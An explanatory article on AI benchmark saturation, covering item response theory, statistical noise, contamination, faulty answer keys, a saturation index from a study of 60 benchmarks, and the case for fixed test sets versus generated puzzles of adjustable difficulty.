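# Benchmark saturation and tasks with adjustable difficulty

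## What benchmark saturation is

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each scored question or task is called an item. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question, a maths problem with one numerical answer, or a bug to fix in a real program. Usually the rule marks each answer right or wrong, and the model's score, or accuracy, is the share of items it gets right. Most well-known benchmarks are fixed test sets, so every model is tested on the same items.

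A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from chance. Models improved so quickly on GLUE, an early collection of language tests, that researchers followed it with a harder one, SuperGLUE. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites this as a typical case. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, several leading models have passed 90%, and developers have begun to leave it out of their published results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models whose developers publish no MMLU score, but adds that a developer may also drop a test because of cost or positioning. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026)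 found high saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined.

### Why very high and very low scores say little

Item response theory, a body of statistics that grew up around educational testing, gives the clearest account of the problem. It places models and items on one scale. A model has an ability, an item has a difficulty, and the chance P that the model gets the item right depends on the distance between the two:

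P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The curve is S-shaped. P is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, and it flattens out towards 1 when ability is much higher than difficulty and towards 0 when it is much lower. Nobody observes ability or difficulty directly, so statisticians estimate both from a table of which models got which items right, choosing the values that make the table most probable. A model rates highly if it passes items that other models fail, and an item rates as hard if able models fail it. The zero point is a convention, and analysts usually set it at the average model's ability.

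The other factor is noise. A model that would get half of all questions of some kind right will rarely get exactly half of any particular 500. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays for this reason, and for an accuracy P on n items it is √(P(1−P)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model at 50% on 164 items. With 500 items, it is 2.2 points. *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, from the US standards agency NIST, says this formula is suitable for estimating how a model would do on the wider population of similar items. The resulting error is too large if the aim is only to estimate how the model does on exactly these items.

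Suppose two models with abilities 1.0 and 1.5 each answer 500 items of equal difficulty. The standard error of the gap between the models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Item difficulty | Score, ability 1.0 | Score, ability 1.5 | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.25 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
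| 5.5 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Every row compares the same two models, so the real difference between them doesn't change. On the easy items, the weaker model would tie with or beat the stronger one in about one run out of five. On the items of difficulty 1.25, where the scores are about 44% and 56%, that would happen less than once in ten thousand runs. Items far too hard for both models are exactly as uninformative as items far too easy, as the last row shows. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors, which would take about 2,200 easy items to reach. Matching the evidence from 500 items of difficulty 1.25 would take about 9,100 easy items.

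The slope of the curve is P(1−P), so a small difference d in ability produces a gap in scores of about d × P(1−P). Noise also shrinks near the ends of the scale, which is why a score of 98% has a small error bar, but it shrinks only with the square root of P(1−P), so the gap shrinks faster than the noise. P(1−P) is also the information that one right-or-wrong answer carries about ability, a standard result set out in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026). It peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5 and approaches zero at either end, falling to 0.018 when P is 98.2%.

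Real items also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, which a second parameter, discrimination, measures. It multiplies the distance between ability and difficulty in the formula, making the curve steeper or shallower, and the information becomes discrimination squared times P(1−P). Doubling an item's discrimination therefore quadruples its peak information. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Low discrimination can be a warning sign, since many of the low-discrimination items that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) examined in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* had wrong labels.

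The theory cannot reliably estimate difficulty at the extremes. If every model passes an item, the data show only that the item is easy for all of them, and its estimated difficulty falls towards minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting. The theory also simplifies by giving each model a single ability number, when a benchmark that mixes algebra with history may need more than one.

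Still, the main prediction holds for real models. Hofmann and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, to test the language model OLMo2-7B during the last 30% of its training. Its accuracy on 500 randomly chosen items fluctuated around one level, but its estimated ability, measured on 500 items that a program matched to the model as it improved, kept rising to the end. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve would have concluded that the model had stopped improving at what HellaSwag measures.

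When a benchmark saturates, right-or-wrong scores stop providing information about the models' relative ability, but the answers themselves may still contain some. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on items that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. A judge model compared correct solutions from the next half-year's models, in pairs, with correct solutions from earlier models, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict each new model's ability on harder items. The squared error was about a fifth of that from assuming that every new model equalled the average earlier one. The method is not yet dependable. In maths and science, it did no better than that assumption in four of ten periods, and judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

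### Ceiling, floor and stagnation

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can reach in practice, which may be below 100%. Its floor is the score a model gets with none of the ability being tested. The floor is close to 0% on open-ended problems and about 25% on four-option multiple choice questions, where a model can score by guessing.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. Where only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. For example, five models may all score between 31% and 33% on a hard test because it is too small or too noisy to separate them, or because they all lack the same skill. If they lack the same skill, a new kind of model could spread the scores out again. The distinction is hard to apply because the true ceiling is seldom known. Akhtar and colleagues use the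 best observed score as a stand-in, and they concede that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

Neither term depends on whether models match human performance. Suppose that human experts average 70% on a test and three models score 75%, 83% and 91%. All three models beat the experts, but with enough items the test can still rank them easily. Human baselines are also often missing, and researchers have measured the existing ones inconsistently.

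### Why scores rise

The welcome cause of saturation is that models get better at the task, but other causes can produce a similar curve. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a small experiment that compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model by their average accuracy over six benchmarks. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples scored 42.5%, the one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the six benchmarks scored 53.3%, and the one trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 61.2%. The second version still scored higher than the third on two of the benchmarks, so a reader could not tell from the scores alone which version had trained on them.

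Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Developers commonly screen for it by searching for matching text, which misses reworded items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded versions of test items. Scores rose even on other items from the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any form, but there was no such gain on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, the effect was about as large as that of exact copies, or larger. Improvement on a benchmark's unseen items is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it appears.

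Repeated optimisation against one test raises scores even without a leak. A developer who tries many versions of a model and publishes the best is partly selecting for luck. If ten versions of equal ability each score around 50% on 500 items and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be 3.4 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this happening on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, where submitting several versions and keeping the best tended to favour large companies. How quickly a test becomes unreliable depends on how much its owner reveals. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), when a leaderboard uses a small, fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed for reliable results grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With more criteria, even if their number grows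 only logarithmically, the number of items needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 then requires ten times as many items, compared with twice as many under logarithmic growth.

How much any of this inflates the scores of leading models is less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that the big laboratories report and on those they do not, and found no statistically significant sign of special optimisation or selective reporting. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison is crude because it counts a benchmark as a target if any leading laboratory has published even one score on it.

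Wrong answer keys, by contrast, cap scores. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly gets about 95%, and any score above that doesn't reflect greater skill. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with hidden tests that decide whether a fix is correct. Its top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's engineers had audited 138 problems that an earlier model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name the problem never mentions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no correct fix could pass them, the real ceiling was near 84%, so scores had seemed to stagnate around 80% because they were already close to the maximum.

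Contamination can also raise a model's score above such a cap. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not specify. The model's written reasoning named a software release that included the parameter, which it had evidently learned from the release notes.

On SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The faulty scoring had raised results as well as lowered them, because some tests were too lax and let incomplete fixes pass. If every broken task had rejected correct work, models could not have reached 80.3%.

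### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and covers its subject properly, models clustered near the ceiling have mastered the task. Someone who only wants to know whether current models can do school arithmetic can find out from a saturated arithmetic test. Saturation is a problem for people who need to rank models or know how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, such as safety evaluators deciding which models call for stronger safeguards.

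Benchmark builders have tried four ways of getting that information back. Some renew fixed test sets by repairing faulty items and adding new or harder ones. Others write a generator, a program that produces fresh items with their answers, and make its tasks structurally harder as models improve, for instance by adding objects or rules. A third group sets a generator's difficulty levels by measured performance, so a level counts as hard if a chosen reference model often fails it. A fourth group increases the load until the model breaks down and reports the largest load it handles at a stated success rate.

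## The case for fixed test sets

The oldest response to saturation is to write a better test. Supporters of this approach argue that a large set of expert-written questions, replaced once models master it, is still the best way to compare models. Such a test can cover real subjects, outsiders can check its quality, and every model answers the same questions.

### Real subjects, checkable quality, one yardstick

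Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known recent attempt. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025 and later settled on 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed, competing for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A program could not have produced most of these questions, because it would have had to work out the right answer to each one. That is easy for arithmetic or logic puzzles but close to impossible for most of medicine, history or classical languages.

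The same goes for practical work. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects, and each submitted change is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, gives FrontierCode 15% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine benchmarks.

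Critics can also examine fixed questions. Scale AI's results page for *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how the makers cleaned up the benchmark before the final version. They removed every error that members of the public had correctly reported through a bounty scheme. They also found questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but wrongly without one, checked these by hand, and dropped those whose answers were easy to find online. Models scored about the same afterwards.

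Many errors seem to have survived. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong, according to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then published a checked and repaired version and classified the errors. Akhtar and colleagues also found documented problems, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Checking a fixed test set therefore often reveals faults, but people can at least repair the ones they find.

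The third advantage is that every model answers the same questions. No model gets an easier set by luck, and comparing two models question by question also reduces statistical noise. Regulators have a particular interest in measures that don't change. In slides on their study, Akhtar and colleagues cite Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the classification of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, as one place where benchmarks affect decisions. They also warn that a fixed list of benchmarks is a weakness in such rules, because benchmarks often go stale faster than officials can update the list.

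Even when the questions are identical, however, scores can depend on how the tester handles refusals. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refuses some science questions as a safety measure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The score was 93.18% when Vals AI passed the refused questions to another Claude model, and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures.

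### How quickly fixed tests wear out

Akhtar and colleagues studied which design choices keep a benchmark useful. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards. They then added some highly cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 are all text-based and range in age from one month to nine and a half years.

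For each benchmark, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They estimate the standard error of a score s as

SE(s) = √(s(1−s) / n_eff), where n_eff = √n

This is the usual formula for a score on n items, except that a much smaller "effective" number of items, n_eff, replaces n. The standard error of the gap between the two models is then

SE_gap = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

The last two steps express the gap in standard errors and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

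R_norm = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S_index = exp(−R_norm²)

When the first and fifth models tie, R_norm is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" at an index of 0.7 or more (a gap of about 0.6 standard errors or less) and "very high" at 0.9 or more. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

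Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this raw trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that considered all the properties together, though, age and the number of items had the most consistent links with the index. Older tests were more saturated, and larger ones were less so. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that scores converge because developers work repeatedly against an unchanging target, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that people write tests to challenge the models of their day, so old tests are usually easy.

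The finding that most favors fixed test sets is that benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. The evidence is fairly thin, because expert-written, crowdsourced and machine-made tests differed a lot in age, and the study could not fully separate the effect of age from that of authorship.

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference between public and private benchmarks and conclude that secrecy does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect. Keeping test data private does make contamination less likely, and a high score on questions that no developer has seen is easier to believe. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of its index that rests on private test material to 40% in September 2026 to prevent gaming, and raised it to 60% in October.

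The 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, were about as saturated as the 31 with open-ended answers. Benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the rest.

### How far to trust the index

The weak point in this method is the effective number of items. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would have had tiny standard errors with the full number. A benchmark of 1,000 items therefore counts as if it had 32. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 89%.

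| Items | Index with √n (the default) | Index with the full n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 (very high) | 0.59 (moderate) |
| 1,000 | 0.85 (high) | 0.005 (very low) |
| 10,000 | 0.59 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |

On 1,000 items, the choice moves the same pair of scores from "high" to "very low". The 3-point gap is 2.3 standard errors when every item is counted, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference, but only 0.4 with the default. Some discount is reasonable, since leaderboards mix results from different prompts and settings and so contain more noise than the basic formula assumes. But there is no particular reason for the discount to be a square root.

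Akhtar and colleagues checked this by switching from √n to n. The ranking of the benchmarks stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore a decent guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but its headline count of 29 depends heavily on a setting that could easily have been different.

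The table also shows that the finding about size is not independent evidence that large benchmarks last longer. Within each column the scores are constant, and the index falls only because the number of items (n) grows. This is partly legitimate, because larger tests separate models better. But the index is calculated partly from n, so a regression of the index on n was likely to find a link.

Akhtar and colleagues give full figures for five benchmarks, so we can repeat the check on real scores. The last column uses their gaps and standard errors but counts every item.

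| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index (default) | Gap in standard errors (default) | Gap in standard errors (full n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 8.7 |

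At the default setting, none of the five gaps reaches two standard errors, even on HLE, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as still strongly separating models. When every item is counted, the top models are clearly different on LiveCodeBench, TruthfulQA and HLE but remain indistinguishable on MATH-500 and LiveBench. MATH-500 and LiveBench are therefore the safest examples of benchmarks that no longer separate the top models.

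The top models score 98% to 99% on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, but only about 79% on LiveBench. The index cannot distinguish these two cases because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling, which puts the leading model at the ceiling on every benchmark. Some of the 29 benchmarks are probably stagnant rather than saturated.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

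### One line of successors

The history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge from 2020, helps in judging the argument for replacing tests. Two harder tests, GPQA (November 2023) and a version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro (2024), took over much of its role. HLE followed in January 2025. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain that they built HLE because models had passed 90% on tests like MMLU. They also kept some questions private to detect models that had overfitted to the public ones.

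GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, when the test appeared. Two years later, the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. The statistical significance of the 4.8-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores depends on the number of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which makes the gap about 1.4 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues list 564, which would make it 2.3.

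By August 2026, the best score among four leading models was 94.1% on GPQA Diamond and 91.6% on MMLU-Pro, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. In September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because it considered the test saturated. The firm's description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists both tests as "legacy", along with MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and the original HLE.

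Scores on HLE started much lower. OpenAI's o1 had the best score at launch, 8.3%, and HLE's makers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a record slightly short of that in February 2026, 48.4%, compared with about 90% for human experts in their own fields. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 60.9%, or 65.0% with tools such as web search, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software company Vellum.

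Those figures include two other Claude models, and with tools all three score within 1.4 points of each other, which is about one standard error on 2,500 questions. Without tools the spread is 4.3 points, or about three standard errors. The same questions therefore still separated these models without tools, but not with them.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from HLE's makers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. The difference between first and third is 3.7 standard errors, so the new version could clearly distinguish leading models. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Opus 5.5 and Astra tied at 78% on reasoning but scored 58% and 50% on knowledge, which accounts for the whole difference between them. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting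 such scores separately, because a single average can hide the part of a test that still distinguishes models. Newer models took the top places within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Each replacement in this line spread the leading models out again, as supporters of fixed tests would predict, but how long the spread lasts varies. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page from a site that catalogues benchmarks, describes the exam as designed to last "a few years rather than a few months". HLE stayed in the index until 21 months after its release, and Artificial Analysis did not say that it was saturated. Other hard tests did not last as long. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems,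 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of abstract puzzles. A month earlier, the best of the four leading models had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Akhtar and colleagues had named ARC-AGI as one of the expert-made benchmarks that were resisting saturation.

### Renewing a test without replacing it

Some builders try to keep a benchmark useful by changing its questions. LiveBench takes new questions from recent sources, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training, and a program can mark the answers objectively. It still has an index of 0.99, the highest of the five in the table above. New questions protect against memorised answers, but they don't help distinguish between models that have all acquired the skill being tested, or that all lack the same skill. To do that, the questions would also have to be harder or more varied.

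Dynabench's contributors deliberately write questions that a current model gets wrong but other people can answer. As models improve, the contributors write questions to challenge the newer ones. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench as an example of a design that resists saturation. They base this on its structure, since Dynabench is not among the 60 benchmarks they measured.

Writing questions against a particular model also makes the first scores hard to interpret. HLE consists of questions chosen because the leading models of the time could not solve them, so low scores at launch were partly a product of the selection. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the author keeps the roughly 500 that it gets wrong. On a second attempt it will get about half of those right, so its score will rise from 0% to about 50% without any improvement in the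 model. The selection is also unfair to the models used for screening, because another model of equal ability will have different weaknesses and score higher.

Deleting the questions that models have mastered is a cheaper way to renew a benchmark. CritPt v2 consists of 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both still solve the missing 30, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%. The gap would shrink from 11 percentage points to about 6, but it would still be 4.4 questions. Deleting solved questions saves money and makes the differences easier to see, but only new questions can add information about which model is better.

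Stricter marking can recover some information from a saturated test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. When a model got credit only for succeeding consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the same five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of this wider spread is arithmetic, since a model with a 98% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed on all four of four attempts 92% of the time, and a model with a 96% chance will do so 85% of the time. But consistency matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model, and single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure it.

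All these repairs conflict with the goal of keeping scores comparable over time. Artificial Analysis held back changes during a run of major model launches in 2026 to keep its scores comparable, then rushed out an interim update because the leading models were improving so quickly. A light revision can leave scores close to where they were. When the firm removed saturated and public questions from AA-Omniscience, its 3,000-question test of factual knowledge, and added new ones, models scored on average only 2 points lower on the benchmark's combined index. Writing and checking new questions is also slow and expensive, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* argues that continual updates therefore struggle to keep pace with the models.

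### Getting more from questions that models have solved

That October 2026 study instead tries to get more information from the old questions. Two models may both solve a problem, one directly and the other after several wrong turns, and right-or-wrong marking gives them the same credit.

The researchers compared four ways of predicting a new model's ability from its correct solutions. They used 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 and tasks in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. Pairwise judging, in which a judge model compares two correct solutions, was the most accurate. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used the average ability of the earlier models. The error was 0.86 for simple features of the text, such as its length, and 1.01 both for embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text, and for having the judge mark one solution at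 a time.

The 5.3-fold improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline is weak. It assumes that new models are on average no better than old ones, which is wrong whenever models are improving. Extending the recent trend would give a stronger baseline. Pairwise judging reduced the error from 2.14 to 0.14 in coding and from 1.39 to 0.26 in cybersecurity, but its improvements in maths and science were not statistically significant.

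When judges calibrated on models from late 2024 assessed maths solutions, they badly underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The error was 0.24 for three ordinary models from the first half of 2025 but 6.20 for five reasoning models from the same period, whose estimates were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on the ability scale. In the basic item-response formula, if one model solves half of the items of a given difficulty, a model 2.5 units higher solves 92% of them. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37. Anyone who relied on these judges would have missed a large jump in ability, which is what safety evaluators most need to notice.

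The method also works best when the models' reasoning is available, and companies often withhold it. Hiding the reasoning made the prediction error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even so, pairwise judging without the reasoning beat the baseline on all six closed commercial models that the researchers tested in coding. The method also requires known abilities for earlier models, which the researchers measured on items those models had not yet mastered. It can keep a fixed test useful for another generation or so of models, but people still have to write harder questions.

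## The case for tasks with adjustable difficulty

Supporters of generators write a program that produces questions, rather than writing ever harder ones by hand. The program can make a fresh instance for every test, so memorised answers don't help. It builds the answer together with the question, so nobody has to look it up. When models master one level, the tester changes a setting to make the questions harder. Because the tester knows the settings behind every instance, they can plot accuracy against difficulty instead of reporting a single average.

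The approach is limited to subjects such as logic, maths, code and games, where a program can work out the answer.

### A brief history

Researchers were using programs to generate test questions long before today's chatbots. In 2015, Facebook's bAbI tasks used a small simulated world to produce short stories with questions, such as where a character had left an object. OpenAI's Procgen (2019) generated new levels for 16 simple video games to test whether a program had learned the game or only particular levels. NPHardEval (2023) applied the idea to language models, with puzzles sorted by computational complexity. Apple's GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned school maths problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and models did worse when only the numbers changed. The models tested are long out of date, but the method spread. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) gathered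 over 100 generators in one library.

### Inside a generator

A logic-grid puzzle gives clues about who lives in a row of houses, and the solver works out the rest. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles in *ZebraLogic*. Their small example contains every part of a generator.

A generator first takes its settings, in this case three houses and three attributes. It also takes a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so anyone who uses the same settings and seed gets the same puzzle.

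Next the program constructs the answer by picking the attributes (name, drink and hobby) and filling the grid at random. Peter, tea and gardening go in house 1, Arnold, water and cooking in house 2, and Eric, milk and photography in house 3. The program then writes all the true clues about this grid that its templates allow.

That is far more clues than needed, so the program tries to remove them one by one. After each removal, a solver checks whether the original grid is still the only arrangement that fits the remaining clues. If another arrangement fits, the program puts the clue back. It stops when it can't remove any more clues, which leaves six in this example.

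| Clue | Arrangements that still fit |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | 216 |
| 1. Arnold is not in house 1 | 144 |
| 2. Eric is the milk drinker | 48 |
| 3. The photographer is not in house 1 | 32 |
| 4. The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker | 6 |
| 5. Arnold is the water drinker | 3 |
| 6. The milk drinker is not in house 2 | 1 |

By clue 4, someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker isn't in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so Eric, who drinks milk, is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold can only be in house 2, so Peter is in house 1 and drinks tea. Eric must then be the photographer and Peter the gardener. Without any one of the six clues, at least two arrangements would fit, and without clue 4, 12 would.

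The remaining parts are the prompt and the scoring program. The prompt contains one solved example, the possible values, the clues and a fixed format for the answer. The scoring program reads the model's grid and counts the puzzle as solved only if all nine cells are right. A random arrangement has a 1 in 216 chance of being right, so random guessing would score close to zero even on a puzzle this small.

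Other generators build candidates more freely and discard the failures. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds only until a stronger argument defeats it. Its program builds a set of arguments, checks that the set contains the kind of conflict the task needs, and computes which claims survive. The benchmark also includes a fixed set of 1,440 accepted instances, so that every model can answer the same questions, and the generator can still produce new ones.

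### Size and search

In a grid with N houses, the N values of one attribute can go into the houses in N! orders, where N! means N × (N−1) × … × 1. The M attributes vary independently, so the number of arrangements is

(N!)^M

A logic puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements. That is 216 for a 3-by-3 grid, 331,776 for 4 by 4 and about 25 billion for 5 by 5. Adding a sixth attribute to the 5-by-5 grid would multiply the number of arrangements by 120, while adding a sixth house would multiply it by 7,776.

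The number of possible arrangements is a poor guide to how much work a puzzle takes, because a good solver doesn't go through them all. A 5-by-5 grid has about 25 billion arrangements, but if the clues state where 20 of the 25 values belong, four for each attribute, elimination supplies the other five. Lin and colleagues therefore added a second measure. They ran a standard solver called Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts, the points where it hits a contradiction and has to backtrack. Puzzles with no conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction, while those with many require testing assumptions. Most of the models they tested struggled beyond about 10 million arrangements or 20 conflicts.

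Difficulty can also vary within a puzzle. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measures it by the smallest number of clues a reader must combine to refute a claim. In the puzzle above, clues 2 and 6 are enough to refute the claim that Eric lives in house 2. Refuting the claim that Peter lives in house 3 takes three clues, such as 1, 2 and 4. The study's harder questions need 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues.

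### Ways to make a task harder

The most common difficulty parameter is the number of objects. Each extra object adds values to track and ways to combine them. In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) looked for puzzle sizes that were suitably difficult for two older OpenAI models. GPT-4o mini solved 36% of puzzles with two objects and three attributes, and the reasoning model o3-mini solved 42% of puzzles with four objects and five attributes.

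More complex rules leave more possibilities open. A clue that puts the tea drinker in house 3 fills a cell at once, but a clue that one person lives somewhere between two others fills none until the solver combines it with more clues. The effect on difficulty may be modest, though. Bruun and Smart used 14 clue types and found no clear pattern in which ones made puzzles harder for o3-mini.

Withholding clues makes a task harder because the solver must infer what it could otherwise read. A Sudoku generator can leave more cells blank, but only until the puzzle has more than one answer. Interactive tasks can withhold more because the model can investigate. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes a task in which the model sets a list of variables to true or false and learns only how many hidden conditions it has satisfied. The most valuable condition depends on k variables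 that appear in no other condition, so a random guess satisfies it with probability 2^−k. The chance of satisfying it at least once in 48 random guesses is about 95% when k is 4 and 17% when k is 8.

Irrelevant material makes the solver decide what to ignore. Bruun and Smart added five useless clues to each puzzle, such as a remark that someone knows snails are molluscs. On the puzzles with four objects and five attributes, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 15 points, give or take 7. The average fall over all sizes was only 3 points, because small puzzles were easy for o3-mini with or without the extra clues. Decoys also reward the wrong choice. In another task from JafariRaviz and colleagues, the model searches a tree where some branches start well and then level off, while others start badly and end high. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found a reward 62% as high as the one found by a simple program that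 explores at random but favors promising branches.

Problems with more dependent steps give a model more chances to fail. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 10 steps about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. *SPARK* (2026) grades its logic problems partly by the length of the chain of rules. Long answers can also exceed the amount of text a model can produce. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n disks, or 255 moves for 8 disks and 1,023 for 10. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) leaves out problems whose solutions wouldn't fit within a model's output limit.

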